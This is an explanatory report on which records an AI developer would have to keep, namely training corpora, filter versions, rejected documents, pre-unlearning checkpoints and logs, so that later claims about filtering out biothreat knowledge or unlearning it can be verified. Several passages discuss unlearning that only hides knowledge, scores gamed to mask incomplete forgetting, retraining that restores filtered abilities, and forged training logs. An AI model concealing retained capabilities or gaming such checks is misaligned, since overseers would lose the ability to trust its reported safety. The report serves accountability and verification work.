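# Record retention duties for training data, filter versions and checkpoints of AI models

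## What has to be kept before a filtering or unlearning claim can be checked later?

A retention duty is an obligation to keep a record for a stated time. Banks and drug manufacturers have had such duties for decades. The idea is newer for artificial intelligence, where the records are the training data, the programs that filtered it, and copies of the model saved at different stages of development.

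Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of text, some of which covers dangerous subjects such as how to make a virus spread more easily. A developer can keep dangerous text out of the training data, which is called filtering. It can also change a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities, which is called unlearning. Outsiders usually learn of either safety measure from a sentence or two in a company document, and anyone who later doubts that claim needs records to check it against.

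It matters whether a developer filtered the training data or used unlearning afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) on text from which they had filtered biology relevant to weapons, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training withstood. A false or exaggerated filtering claim would therefore make a model seem better protected than it is.

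### From raw corpus to release

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot that knows ordinary biology but nothing about enhancing viruses. It first collects text from the web with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, and adds licensed archives, computer code and text written by older models. A corpus is the body of text, images or other data on which a developer trains a model, and the company's collection before filtering is the raw corpus. Real corpora build up over many years. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a crawling period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026 for that model, which went on the European market in September 2026.

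The next thing to keep is the filter. O'Brien and colleagues described theirs in unusual detail, so it can stand in for the imaginary company's. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat-related subjects. Any document in the corpus with two or more of those terms went to a filter classifier, a model that scores documents so that a developer can remove those above a threshold. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1% as much computation as training. Small choices changed the outcome substantially. The word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents meant for the last phase of training, but adding the classifier as a second stage reduced that to 4.96%.

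The record should identify the filter version, which is the exact set of classifier weights, word lists, prompts, thresholds and code used in one filtering run. With the same classifier, a document that scores 0.6 is kept if the threshold is 0.7 but removed if it is 0.5. The rejected set is all the documents that the filter removed from the raw corpus.

The final corpus, which is what enters training, differs somewhat from the raw corpus minus the rejected set, because developers also drop duplicates and change the proportions of what remains. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed by their two-stage filter with others that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025. Someone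 with only the raw corpus and the filter version could easily reconstruct the wrong final corpus.

Training feeds the final corpus to the model in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Some checkpoints also include the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training program needs to resume from that point. The training transcript is the record of the run, made up of the data in order, the code, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. Data and code alone are a weaker record. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExclaveFL* that a checker who had only these would need to repeat the entire training, and might still get a different model because such computations do not give identical results every time.

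The imaginary company now tests its model, finds that some virology slipped through, and turns to unlearning. One established method is circuit breaking. Engineers collect a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones, then train the model so that its internal activity moves away from the original pattern on the harmful texts but stays the same on the harmless ones. This step leaves behind the two sets of texts, the code and, if somebody saved it, the pre-removal checkpoint, meaning the last checkpoint from before unlearning or another removal step. That checkpoint is the only direct evidence of what the model knew beforehand.

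Finally, the company releases one checkpoint, either as open weights that anyone can download or through an interface that users send requests to. It may add safeguards that block certain requests, but these remove nothing from the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

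### What developers say about their filtering

The gpt-oss release is a good test of how far an outsider can check a public filtering claim, since anyone can download the model. In the model card, the report that accompanies a release, OpenAI writes that it filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material built for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

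In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research could not tell from the published results whether the filtering had done anything. The model scored close to OpenAI's comparable models on biology tasks, including a virology test on which Greenblatt would have hoped for a clear drop. Greenblatt guessed that the filter did very little, but put the chance of a big effect at about 40%. A commenter added that OpenAI had not disclosed how much data it removed or how sophisticated its pipeline was, and expected that a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets.

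That spread of opinion is to be expected when there is no unfiltered model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues could measure their filter's effect because they had trained a matching model on the unfiltered corpus. A commercial developer has little reason to pay for a second full training run, so anyone checking the claim later would have to work from the corpus and the filter.

Newer documents are no more specific. The GPT-6 Astra summary, which follows a form under the EU AI Act, states that the text was "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range on the form, but gives no filter threshold or version and no figure for how much OpenAI removed. On illegal content, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, which leaves open whether it used either. Anthropic, in a system card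 of more than 200 pages, describes the filtering in its section on training data as "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". OpenAI did answer the form's questions, and both companies may well have careful filters, but a reader cannot tell from these descriptions. O'Brien and colleagues already found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers who mentioned filtering explained precisely what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they judged its success.

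A filtering claim is easier to check when it names what was excluded. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and that the training data of the protein model ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. A checker can search the final corpus for the excluded material, provided that the corpus still exists. If the claim is only that the data was "filtered for safety", the checker would need the filter version to find out what the developer meant.

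### Documents and artefacts, access and retention

All of the statements above are documents, and even a detailed document cannot replace the artefact it describes, meaning the data, filter or checkpoint itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls model cards and datasheets snapshots, because staff usually compile them by hand to summarise a model at one release. It proposes a running ledger instead, in which a developer would log the sources of each part of the corpus, the filtering policies, the dataset versions and the training configuration behind each released checkpoint. This would be a large improvement, but a ledger entry reading "filter version 3, threshold 0.5" is still a description. Somebody would have to run that version of the filter to learn whether it catches papers on virus enhancement.

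A hash commitment lets a developer show later that a file has not changed since a given date. The developer runs the file through a standard function that produces a short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint or deposits it with a third party on that date. If anyone later changes even a single character of the file, its fingerprint will no longer match. The commitment costs almost nothing to keep and reveals almost nothing about the file's contents, but it cannot be used to recover a file that the developer has deleted.

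The other distinction is a legal one, between access powers and retention duties. An access power gives an authority or auditor the right to see a record, which is useful only if the record still exists. A retention duty requires the record to be kept. A law can contain one without the other. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products) to give regulators information about training data and filtering "upon request", in the wording that Guo and colleagues quote. Other provisions determine whether that requirement covers the artefacts, and for how long. Some US state laws place their duties on frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations.

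Most of the recent progress has been in access for outside evaluators, which developers have granted by agreement. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had provided access through an interface to the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, together with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR was measuring capability, so it did not need the corpus or the filters. Developers have since gone further. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* records that the chief executives of frontier companies have committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of an employee, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. But even an assessor with this access can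 examine only what the developer still has, and cannot check a filter that an engineer deleted months earlier.

A copyright case against OpenAI shows that a power to access records does not ensure that the records have been kept. Authors suing the company sought Books1 and Books2, two book collections it had used to train GPT-3. They had a strong power of access through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. But OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had removed both datasets in July 2022, a year before anyone sued it over training on books, and that it had no duty to preserve them at the time. It later recovered and produced the two datasets, but one employee's original download was not found. The evidence suggested that OpenAI either had not retained the download or had not migrated it to a new system. A preservation order, by which a court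 or regulator forbids the deletion of specified material, would have come too late, since it can only protect material that still exists when the order is made.

### Why the question comes up late

The dispute over Books1 and Books2 was still going on in August 2025, three years after their removal and even longer after the training. Triggers other than lawsuits also take time. For example, an incident may lead investigators to examine a stage of development that nobody had thought worth examining. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents because they arose much earlier in development.

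Test methods also improve. Before O'Brien and colleagues ran their 10,000-step attacks, safeguards added after training had typically held for at most a few hundred steps of retraining. An evaluator who wants to apply a harsher test to an older model needs its weights, and if the model is closed and retired, only the developer has them. A former employee or a puzzling test result can also prompt a check by suggesting that a company's account of its filtering was wrong. When a developer reuses an older filter, the relevant records are older than the model being checked. The filters for gpt-oss came from a model released more than a year earlier, so checking them in 2028 would require files from 2024 or before.

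Some of the files needed for a later check may be deleted before then without anyone meaning to hide them. Checkpoints of large models take up a lot of space, and training software commonly has a setting that keeps the latest few and deletes the rest. A team that repeats a web crawl gets the pages as they are that day, and if the new crawl replaces the old one, the earlier text may be lost. Engineers retrain a filter classifier when they find mistakes in it, and the previous version is lost unless somebody archives it.

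It is hard to say how often this happens, and the best public evidence is mixed. In an opinion that Legal Reader quotes, Judge Ona Wang noted that, according to OpenAI, Books1 and Books2 are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. If so, at least one large developer routinely keeps its training data. The reuse of GPT-4o's filters suggests that OpenAI had kept those too. Neither example shows whether developers keep rejected sets or pre-removal checkpoints, which have less commercial use once a model is released.

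The people who understood the files can also leave while the files remain. The two researchers who created Books1 and Books2 had left OpenAI by the time the court unsealed documents about the datasets, according to a 2024 press report carried by the newsletter Ben's Bites. The loss could be worse with a filter, because the reason for a threshold, or for an exception made for one source, may never have been written down.

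## What can a verifier test with each record, and what is lost without it?

Suppose a verifier, such as a regulator or an outside auditor, uses a developer's archive to check, three years after a model's release, whether the developer kept material on enhancing viruses out of the training data. The archive may hold only some of the files. The final corpus would show what text went into the model, but not how much the filter changed the model's abilities. An old checkpoint might show a difference in ability but not its cause. These tests also assume that the files are genuine, which has to be proved separately.

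### The final corpus

With the final corpus, the verifier can look for hazardous text, for example by searching for particular papers, running word lists, or scoring every document with a better classifier than the developer had at the time. Finding such text is strong evidence that the filter missed it. If the verifier finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret because it depends on how thorough the search was.

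A verifier can use random sampling to bound the share of a corpus that is hazardous. Suppose the verifier draws 3,000 documents at random, experts read them all, and none is hazardous. If a share p of the corpus is hazardous, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean documents in a row is (1 − p)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the corpus is hazardous. In general, n clean draws give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. In a corpus of a billion documents, a bound of 0.1% still allows for up to a million hazardous documents.

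This is a serious problem for real corpora because they are so large. O'Brien and colleagues used about 410 million documents in the main phase of training, so even if a sample of 3,000 were clean, the rest could include as many as 410,000 hazardous documents. That is about 17 times the number of biothreat-related papers used to build their filter. To lower that upper limit to the number of papers, experts would have to read about 50,000 documents and find nothing hazardous.

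The filter's scores make the search much more efficient. Suppose 20,000 hazardous documents passed the filter and entered the billion-document corpus, and 18,000 of them are among the 10 million documents that scored just below the removal threshold. A random sample of 3,000 documents from the whole corpus has only about a 6% chance of including even one hazardous document. If the verifier instead samples 3,000 from the band just below the threshold, it can expect to find about five, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. The verifier needs either each document's score or the classifier that produced the scores to identify this band.

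Sampling near the threshold finds missed documents only if the filter scored them close to it, and it may have given some of them very low scores. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their classifier would do worse on lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions because nearly all its expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they added versions of the papers rewritten in those styles. A developer who skipped this step might have a filter that gives a dangerous lecture a very low score and lets it through. The verifier should spend part of the sample on low-scoring documents, or rank the corpus again with a differently built classifier. Finding no dangerous documents in the band near the threshold puts no bound on how many are among the other 990 million.

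With newer filtering methods, the final corpus alone can mislead a verifier. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, they left the medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. A verifier who searched that corpus would find plenty of medical text and might conclude that nobody had filtered it. To preserve evidence of the filtering, the developer would have to keep the mask, a list of the positions that training skipped, along with the text.

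Even a thorough search that finds nothing shows only that the text is absent, and the model may still have the ability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from English documents with occasional snippets of French, and researchers could still get basic French out of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the relationship between the contents of training data and the resulting capabilities as not yet fully understood. The search also depends on who defines "hazardous", and a verifier who reuses the developer's definition will tend to repeat the developer's mistakes. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a training pool with 0% unsafe images is at 0% only according to the labelling model that built it. In one of its experiments, a generator trained on such a pool still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time.

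If the final corpus is gone but the filter survives, the verifier can run the filter on a similar public corpus and estimate how much it would have missed. This is a reasonable test of the filter but gives little information about licensed or private sources that the public corpus lacks. If both are gone, the verifier can test only the model.

### The filter version

A verifier who has the filter version can run documents of known content through it and count the mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their 6,178-term word list. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the biothreat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were biothreat-related. They intended this trade-off, in which the list misses little but removes a lot of harmless text.

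A good score on test documents does not guarantee a good filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled data, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless documents. The best detector was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small one. Filtering with both slightly increased the trained model's weapons knowledge, whereas filtering with the small model alone reduced it.

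Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents were too different from the synthetic ones. A filter that passes a laboratory test may therefore still have failed in the actual run. A verifier can find out by running the filter on the raw corpus, or a sample of it, and having experts check both the documents it removes and the ones it keeps.

The exact threshold matters as much as the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for two models with the same classifier in both phases, using a threshold of 0.0105 for one model and 0.5 for the other. A model card could truthfully describe both filters in the same words, even though in the last phase the lower threshold removed about 5% of documents and the higher one 2%.

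A later version of the classifier, even an improved one, is a poor substitute for the one the developer used, because it may give the verifier quite different results. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time. When they deliberately added errors to its labels, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective.

If the filter version is lost but the rejected set and the final corpus both survive, the verifier can do without it for most purposes. The two sets show which documents the filter removed and which it kept, and the verifier could train an imitation of the filter on them to rank documents by how close they came to removal. If only the final corpus survives, the verifier can still measure its contents, but cannot tell whether a filter removed hazardous text or the sources happened not to contain any.

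### The rejected set

With the rejected set, a verifier can test whether the material a developer filtered out was actually dangerous. A developer could announce that it removed 8% of its documents when most of what it removed was harmless biology or spam. Chen and colleagues manually reviewed samples of what their classifier had flagged and found that these matched the content they were targeting. An outsider could repeat this check in a few days. Hazardous documents should be common in the rejected set, so a sample of a few hundred is enough to estimate the share of correct removals to within several percentage points.

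Passing this test shows that the filter removed the right kind of material, but not that it removed all of it. To check that, a verifier has to sample both the rejected set and the final corpus. The verifier can also use the rejected set to test the model. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than comparable text it has never processed, so unusually good predictions on the rejected documents would suggest that some of them, or copies of them, got into training anyway.

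Of all the records, a verifier can most easily do without the rejected set, provided that the raw corpus and the filter version still exist, because running the filter on the corpus reproduces it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered data as a precaution, but they published their code and had started from a public web corpus, so an outsider could probably regenerate most of it. A commercial developer's raw corpus is private. If a later crawl has replaced it, the rejected set may be the only copy of the removed text, and without that set the verifier has only a documented percentage.

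### An unfiltered model for comparison

Corpus and filter show what a developer removed. To learn what this did to the model, the verifier needs to know how the model would have turned out otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues had an unfiltered twin for this, with the same design and the same number of training tokens. The main results, with 25% being the score for guessing on both biothreat tests, were:

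| Filter | Removed, main phase | Removed, last phase | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Word list in both phases | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Word list, with classifier added in last phase | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34% | 27% | 58% |

The drop in biothreat knowledge and the lack of any clear decline elsewhere can be seen only by comparison with the top row. So can the finding that filtering withstands retraining better than circuit breaking, because the model that O'Brien and colleagues protected with circuit breaking alone was the unfiltered one. One important result, that filtered models could still answer biothreat questions well if the prompt included a passage with the answer, would have been just as clear without the unfiltered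 model. The table also gives a reason not to judge a filter by how much it removes, since the third model lost about half as many documents as the second in the last phase and did about as well.

Without the unfiltered twin, a verifier might compare the filtered model with other models of similar size and greatly overestimate the filter's effect. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions, 30 points above the model filtered with the word list. The unfiltered twin scored 43%, so the filter accounts for about 8 of those points. The rest is probably because Meta trained on far more data and tuned its model more carefully.

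A verifier with no baseline might also wrongly conclude that a filter had failed. On the full benchmark, the model trained on data filtered with the word list scored 40%, well above chance. But O'Brien and colleagues found that three other language models could answer 405 of the benchmark's 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone, and they dropped those questions for the scores in the table.

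Filtering can count as a success even when its effect is small, as Anthropic's results show. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance (2.9 points out of 8.7), with no significant drop on ordinary tests. A verifier who had only the filtered model would be very unlikely to detect a 2.9-point difference. A company that reported only "a 33% reduction" would also make this modest result sound better than the two scores do.

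*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports the most detailed newer comparison, between filtered and unfiltered versions of a protein model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one task, predicting how mutations affect a protein, removing all viral proteins from the training data clearly reduced the largest model's average performance on viral proteins. But most of the loss was in a single family, the retroviruses, which include HIV, and performance barely changed for the family that includes influenza. A developer could honestly report that filtering had weakened the model on viruses, but a verifier with the unfiltered version and the list of removed families would find that this was not true of influenza.

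The DNA model Evo 2 has no such twin trained on unfiltered data. Other researchers have improved some of its risky abilities by training it further on the excluded viral genomes. As the protein study notes, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is impossible to say whether the further training restored all or only part of the lost ability.

If no matching model trained on unfiltered data exists, the verifier's best substitute is to train two small models, one on the final corpus and one on that corpus with the rejected set put back in. A government agency could afford this, since a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs for O'Brien and colleagues' project. The comparison requires both sets of data, which is probably the strongest reason to keep the rejected set.

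A small pair would tend to understate the effect. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective with size. Filtering individual tokens left their largest models about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for filtering whole documents. In the protein study, the loss in predicting mutations was statistically significant only in the two largest models. If a small pair shows a clear difference, the filter probably mattered in the full-size model too, but a small pair that shows no difference is only weak evidence that the filter didn't matter.

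### The pre-removal checkpoint

With unlearning, the comparison model is the model as it was just before the removal step, so the developer only has to save a copy.

Suppose the released model answers 27% of a set of virology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. It could give the same answers for any of three reasons: it never learned the subject, it learned the subject and then lost it through unlearning, or the knowledge is still in its weights and unlearning only suppressed its expression.

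The verifier can settle the first of these directly by testing the pre-removal checkpoint. If it also scores 27%, unlearning had nothing to remove that this test can measure, and the company's claim is unfounded. If it scores 60%, the removal step changed something, and the verifier can run the same test on other subjects to see what else was lost.

Telling removal from suppression takes more work, and most methods compare the weights from before and after unlearning. *Erase or Hide* (2025) proposes measuring how much each neuron contributes to an unwanted answer in both versions. If the neurons that supported the answer now contribute less, this points to real removal. If they contribute as much as before but other neurons now counteract them, the knowledge is still there but suppressed. Another method is to mix the weights of the two checkpoints in varying proportions and test each mixture.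 *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) did this and found that, as the proportions shifted from the original model to the unlearned one, the mixtures first stopped repeating the target text and only later lost the underlying knowledge. A developer who stopped early would have a model that no longer repeats the text but still contains the knowledge.

The largest such comparison so far suggests that suppression is common. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 publicly available models that had learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned some of them by one of eight methods. They looked only at questions where the model no longer gave the answer, and checked whether words from the answer still ranked highly in its internal activity. They then placed each model on a scale between two others, the original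 model before unlearning and one that had never trained on the facts:

score = (unlearned − never trained) / (original − never trained)

Each term is the share of questions whose answer was still detectable inside that model. For example, if the share is 30% for the unlearned model, 10% for the model that never trained on the facts and 40% for the original, the score is (30 − 10)/(40 − 10), or about 0.67. A score of 1 means the knowledge is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means the model resembles one that never had it. The median across the 398 models was 0.69, and in 85% of them the facts were more accessible than in the model that never trained on them. Without the original model, the denominator cannot be calculated, and a reading of 30% for the unlearned model could mean almost complete removal or almost none.

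The score also partly predicts how a model responds to further training. Models with higher scores generally needed fewer training steps before the facts came back (a correlation of −0.70). The correlation with how many of the facts came back was weaker, at 0.35 overall and 0.18 among models that had passed the usual output tests, which are the ones a developer would be likely to release. The method was close to useless for predicting which individual facts would return.

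Results from Song and colleagues give a good reason to require developers to keep the checkpoint even after they have run a test like this at release and filed the result. When they trained models specifically to lower the score, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that returned after further training rose from 28% to 39%, so the better score hid worse forgetting. A company could unintentionally cause the same problem by choosing whichever version did best on its internal test. A verifier with the checkpoint can apply a test that the developer did not know about, which is impossible with only an old report.

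A verifier can use the pre-removal checkpoint to measure how far the released model has moved from the original. Knowing exactly how far it should have moved requires a model that never trained on the material, and for a commercial model this usually does not exist. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that unlearning should be judged against such a retrained model. That is right in principle, but in practice a verifier will often have to rely on the checkpoint alone.

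### What the released model shows by itself

If every earlier version is gone, the verifier can still test the released model. If that model explains a supposedly removed technique, this is conclusive evidence that the knowledge remains, whether the verifier drew it out through ordinary questions, unusual prompts or direct manipulation of the model's internal activity.

Failing to find the knowledge is much weaker evidence. Such tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, as O'Brien and colleagues note about their own attacks, because a stronger attack may succeed. Jang, Lee and colleagues (*Suppression or Deletion*, 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers and found that most of them left the supposedly forgotten information largely recoverable from the internal layers, although tests of the outputs had not revealed this.

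If a verifier has only the model, the most informative test is to train it further. If the model relearns a subject suspiciously fast, some of the knowledge was probably still there. The test is cleanest when the training text is unrelated to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The protection from circuit breaking rapidly wore off, while the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions did not change. General encyclopedia text is very unlikely to teach a model specialist virology, so a recovery after such training means that the knowledge was already in the weights. The verifier needs access to the weights for this test, not just the ability to send queries, but does not need an earlier checkpoint.

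Relearning on relevant text is harder to interpret without a reference, because any model will eventually learn a subject if it is trained on it. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with models retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less than the retrained ones after the same amount of further training. On celebrity faces, they all recovered more. The same speed of recovery could therefore be reassuring in one setting and alarming in another. Deciding when a model has recovered also requires a baseline. In the protein study, a filtered model counted as "recovered" once it matched its unfiltered twin, and this made it possible to estimate the cost of undoing the filter at under $80 for the largest model.

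Closed models are even harder to test. If the verifier can only send questions through the public interface, they cannot tell whether a refusal comes from missing knowledge, training to refuse, or a separate safeguard that blocks the answer. Access to a version without those separate safeguards rules out the last possibility but does not distinguish between the first two.

### Intermediate checkpoints

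Intermediate checkpoints show when a model acquired an ability. Suppose a released model does well on a virology test despite the filter, and the developer kept 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and a record of the data order. The verifier can run the same test on each checkpoint. If the score jumps between the 62nd and the 63rd, the source is probably among the documents the model was trained on in that interval. For a corpus the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used, this would cut the search from 410 million documents to about 4 million. If the score rose gradually, the source would be much harder to trace.

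These checkpoints also separate the phases of training, which may have used different filters. O'Brien and colleagues published the checkpoints from the end of the main phase, before training on the last 50 billion tokens, which included a larger share of scientific text. If a developer carefully filtered its web data but not the specialist data it added later, a verifier could detect this by comparing the checkpoint from before the addition with the final model, but not from the final model alone.

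Checkpoints can also help a verifier test whether a model was trained on a particular document. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that a language model is best at predicting a piece of training text just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. A checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on a document is therefore a much better place to look for traces of it than the released model. However, Choi and colleagues accept that any test using much less compute than repeating the training will almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points. A few hundred dangerous papers in a corpus of hundreds of millions is a change of that size.

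Without intermediate checkpoints, the verifier can still test the final model and search the whole corpus, but has to guess where to start searching. Keeping even a few checkpoints, such as one from the end of each training phase, would preserve much of the benefit.

### Logs

Logs include the configuration of each filtering run, each document's score and whether it was kept or removed, the settings for unlearning, and test results from the time. A verifier mainly uses them to check whether the filter covered the whole corpus. The numbers of documents kept, removed as hazardous and removed as duplicates should add up to the number in the raw corpus, and each source in the final corpus should appear in a filtering run. If the code repositories or the licensed journals are missing from the runs, the verifier knows to sample them first. Computing time is also a rough check, because a classifier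 that ran for ten minutes cannot have processed a billion documents.

Any reasonable log also records how much data the developer filtered and how much computation the filtering used. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), model cards often omit both figures.

A verifier can use consistent logs to confirm that a process ran, but not that it worked. Chen and colleagues' two-step filter, for example, would have left orderly logs. Document-level scores are an exception, because the verifier can use them to sample documents near the threshold even if the classifier is lost. They also take up little space, since a score and an identifier for each of a billion documents would fit on an ordinary laptop.

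If the logs are gone but the artefacts remain, the verifier can reconstruct most of the numbers by counting documents and running the filter again. The history of the decisions is harder to recover. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. If, for example, a developer relaxed its threshold to protect the model's chemistry scores, the filter version would contain the final setting but not the stricter one it tried first.

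## How can a verifier know that the kept records are the ones used in training?

A developer who trained on hazardous papers could keep a second, clean corpus and give that to a verifier, who would find no hazardous papers in it. An engineer could also archive the wrong version by mistake, such as version 12 of a corpus when the training run used version 11. The verifier therefore needs to know that the files have not changed since a certain date, and that training on them produced the released model. Cryptography can show with little computation that a file is unchanged. Linking the file to the model is much harder, and the largest published demonstrations are still far below commercial scale.

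### Hash commitments and Merkle trees

The fingerprint in a hash commitment is called a hash. With a standard function such as SHA-256, it is 32 bytes long however large the file is. A developer could publish one hash for its whole corpus, but a verifier would then need every byte of the corpus to check it, and the hash would no longer match if the developer later had to delete a document.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing in stages. With a corpus of eight documents, the developer first hashes each document. The developer then joins the hashes of documents 1 and 2 and hashes the result, and does the same for 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. This leaves four hashes. Repeating the pairing leaves two hashes, then one, called the root, which the developer publishes.

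Suppose the developer later wants to prove that document 3 was in the corpus. It hands over the document and three hashes: the hash of document 4, the hash covering documents 1 and 2, and the hash covering documents 5 to 8. The verifier hashes document 3, joins the result to the hash of document 4, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other two hashes to compute the root. If it matches the published root, document 3 was in the corpus, because nobody can feasibly find a different document that would produce the same root.

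Each doubling of the corpus adds only one hash to the proof. A tree for a billion documents needs 30 levels, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. The proof for one document is therefore 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A regulator could store the root for years, then name 3,000 random positions and ask for the documents there. The proofs would total less than 3 megabytes, and the developer could not swap an awkward document for a harmless one after learning which positions the regulator had chosen. If the developer has had to delete a document, it can keep that document's hash, and the proofs for all the others will still work.

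Publishing the hashes of individual documents would reveal a little about the corpus, because anyone with a copy of a document could hash it and look for a match. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it, but then has to keep the salts too.

Developers can also use hashes to make later changes to a training run's records detectable. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, describes a simple ledger for this. After each training step or at each checkpoint, the developer records which documents it used, the model's test results and a hash of the new weights, then hashes this entry with the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry would change every later hash. An auditor checks that the document list matches the published root, the chain leads to the published final hash, the first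 and last weights are the expected ones, and the recorded results are consistent. But a developer who invented the whole ledger before publishing it could pass these checks, because the auditor does not repeat any of the training.

A hash commitment cannot restore deleted data, and one made after an incident shows only that the file has not changed since then. Most importantly, a developer could commit to a clean corpus and then train on a different one, or on the clean corpus plus a few thousand undeclared papers, and the commitment would still be valid.

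### Tying the corpus to the weights

Research on this question began with disputes over who owns a model. In proof-of-learning, a 2021 method, the owner saves checkpoints during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each ends close to the next saved checkpoint. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that attackers later found ways to construct logs that pass this check with less work than honest training.

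A dishonest developer is harder to guard against than someone who has stolen a model, because the developer has the real records and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. Choi and colleagues designed Proof-of-Training-Data for this case. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, and the verifier tests whether it is the true one. Without further rules, the developer could easily make a false transcript, for example by claiming that the final weights were the random starting weights.

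Choi and colleagues prevent this by having the developer derive the run's random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

The developer computes a seed by hashing the training documents together with a 32-bit random number that it picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents in training. Changing one character in one document gives an unrelated order, so if the developer later swapped in a clean corpus, the resulting order would not fit its checkpoints. The developer has to compute the seed this way before training starts, and a retention duty imposed afterwards cannot replace this step.

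To check whether the checkpoints fit the data order, the verifier looks for the short-lived advantage that a model has on text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

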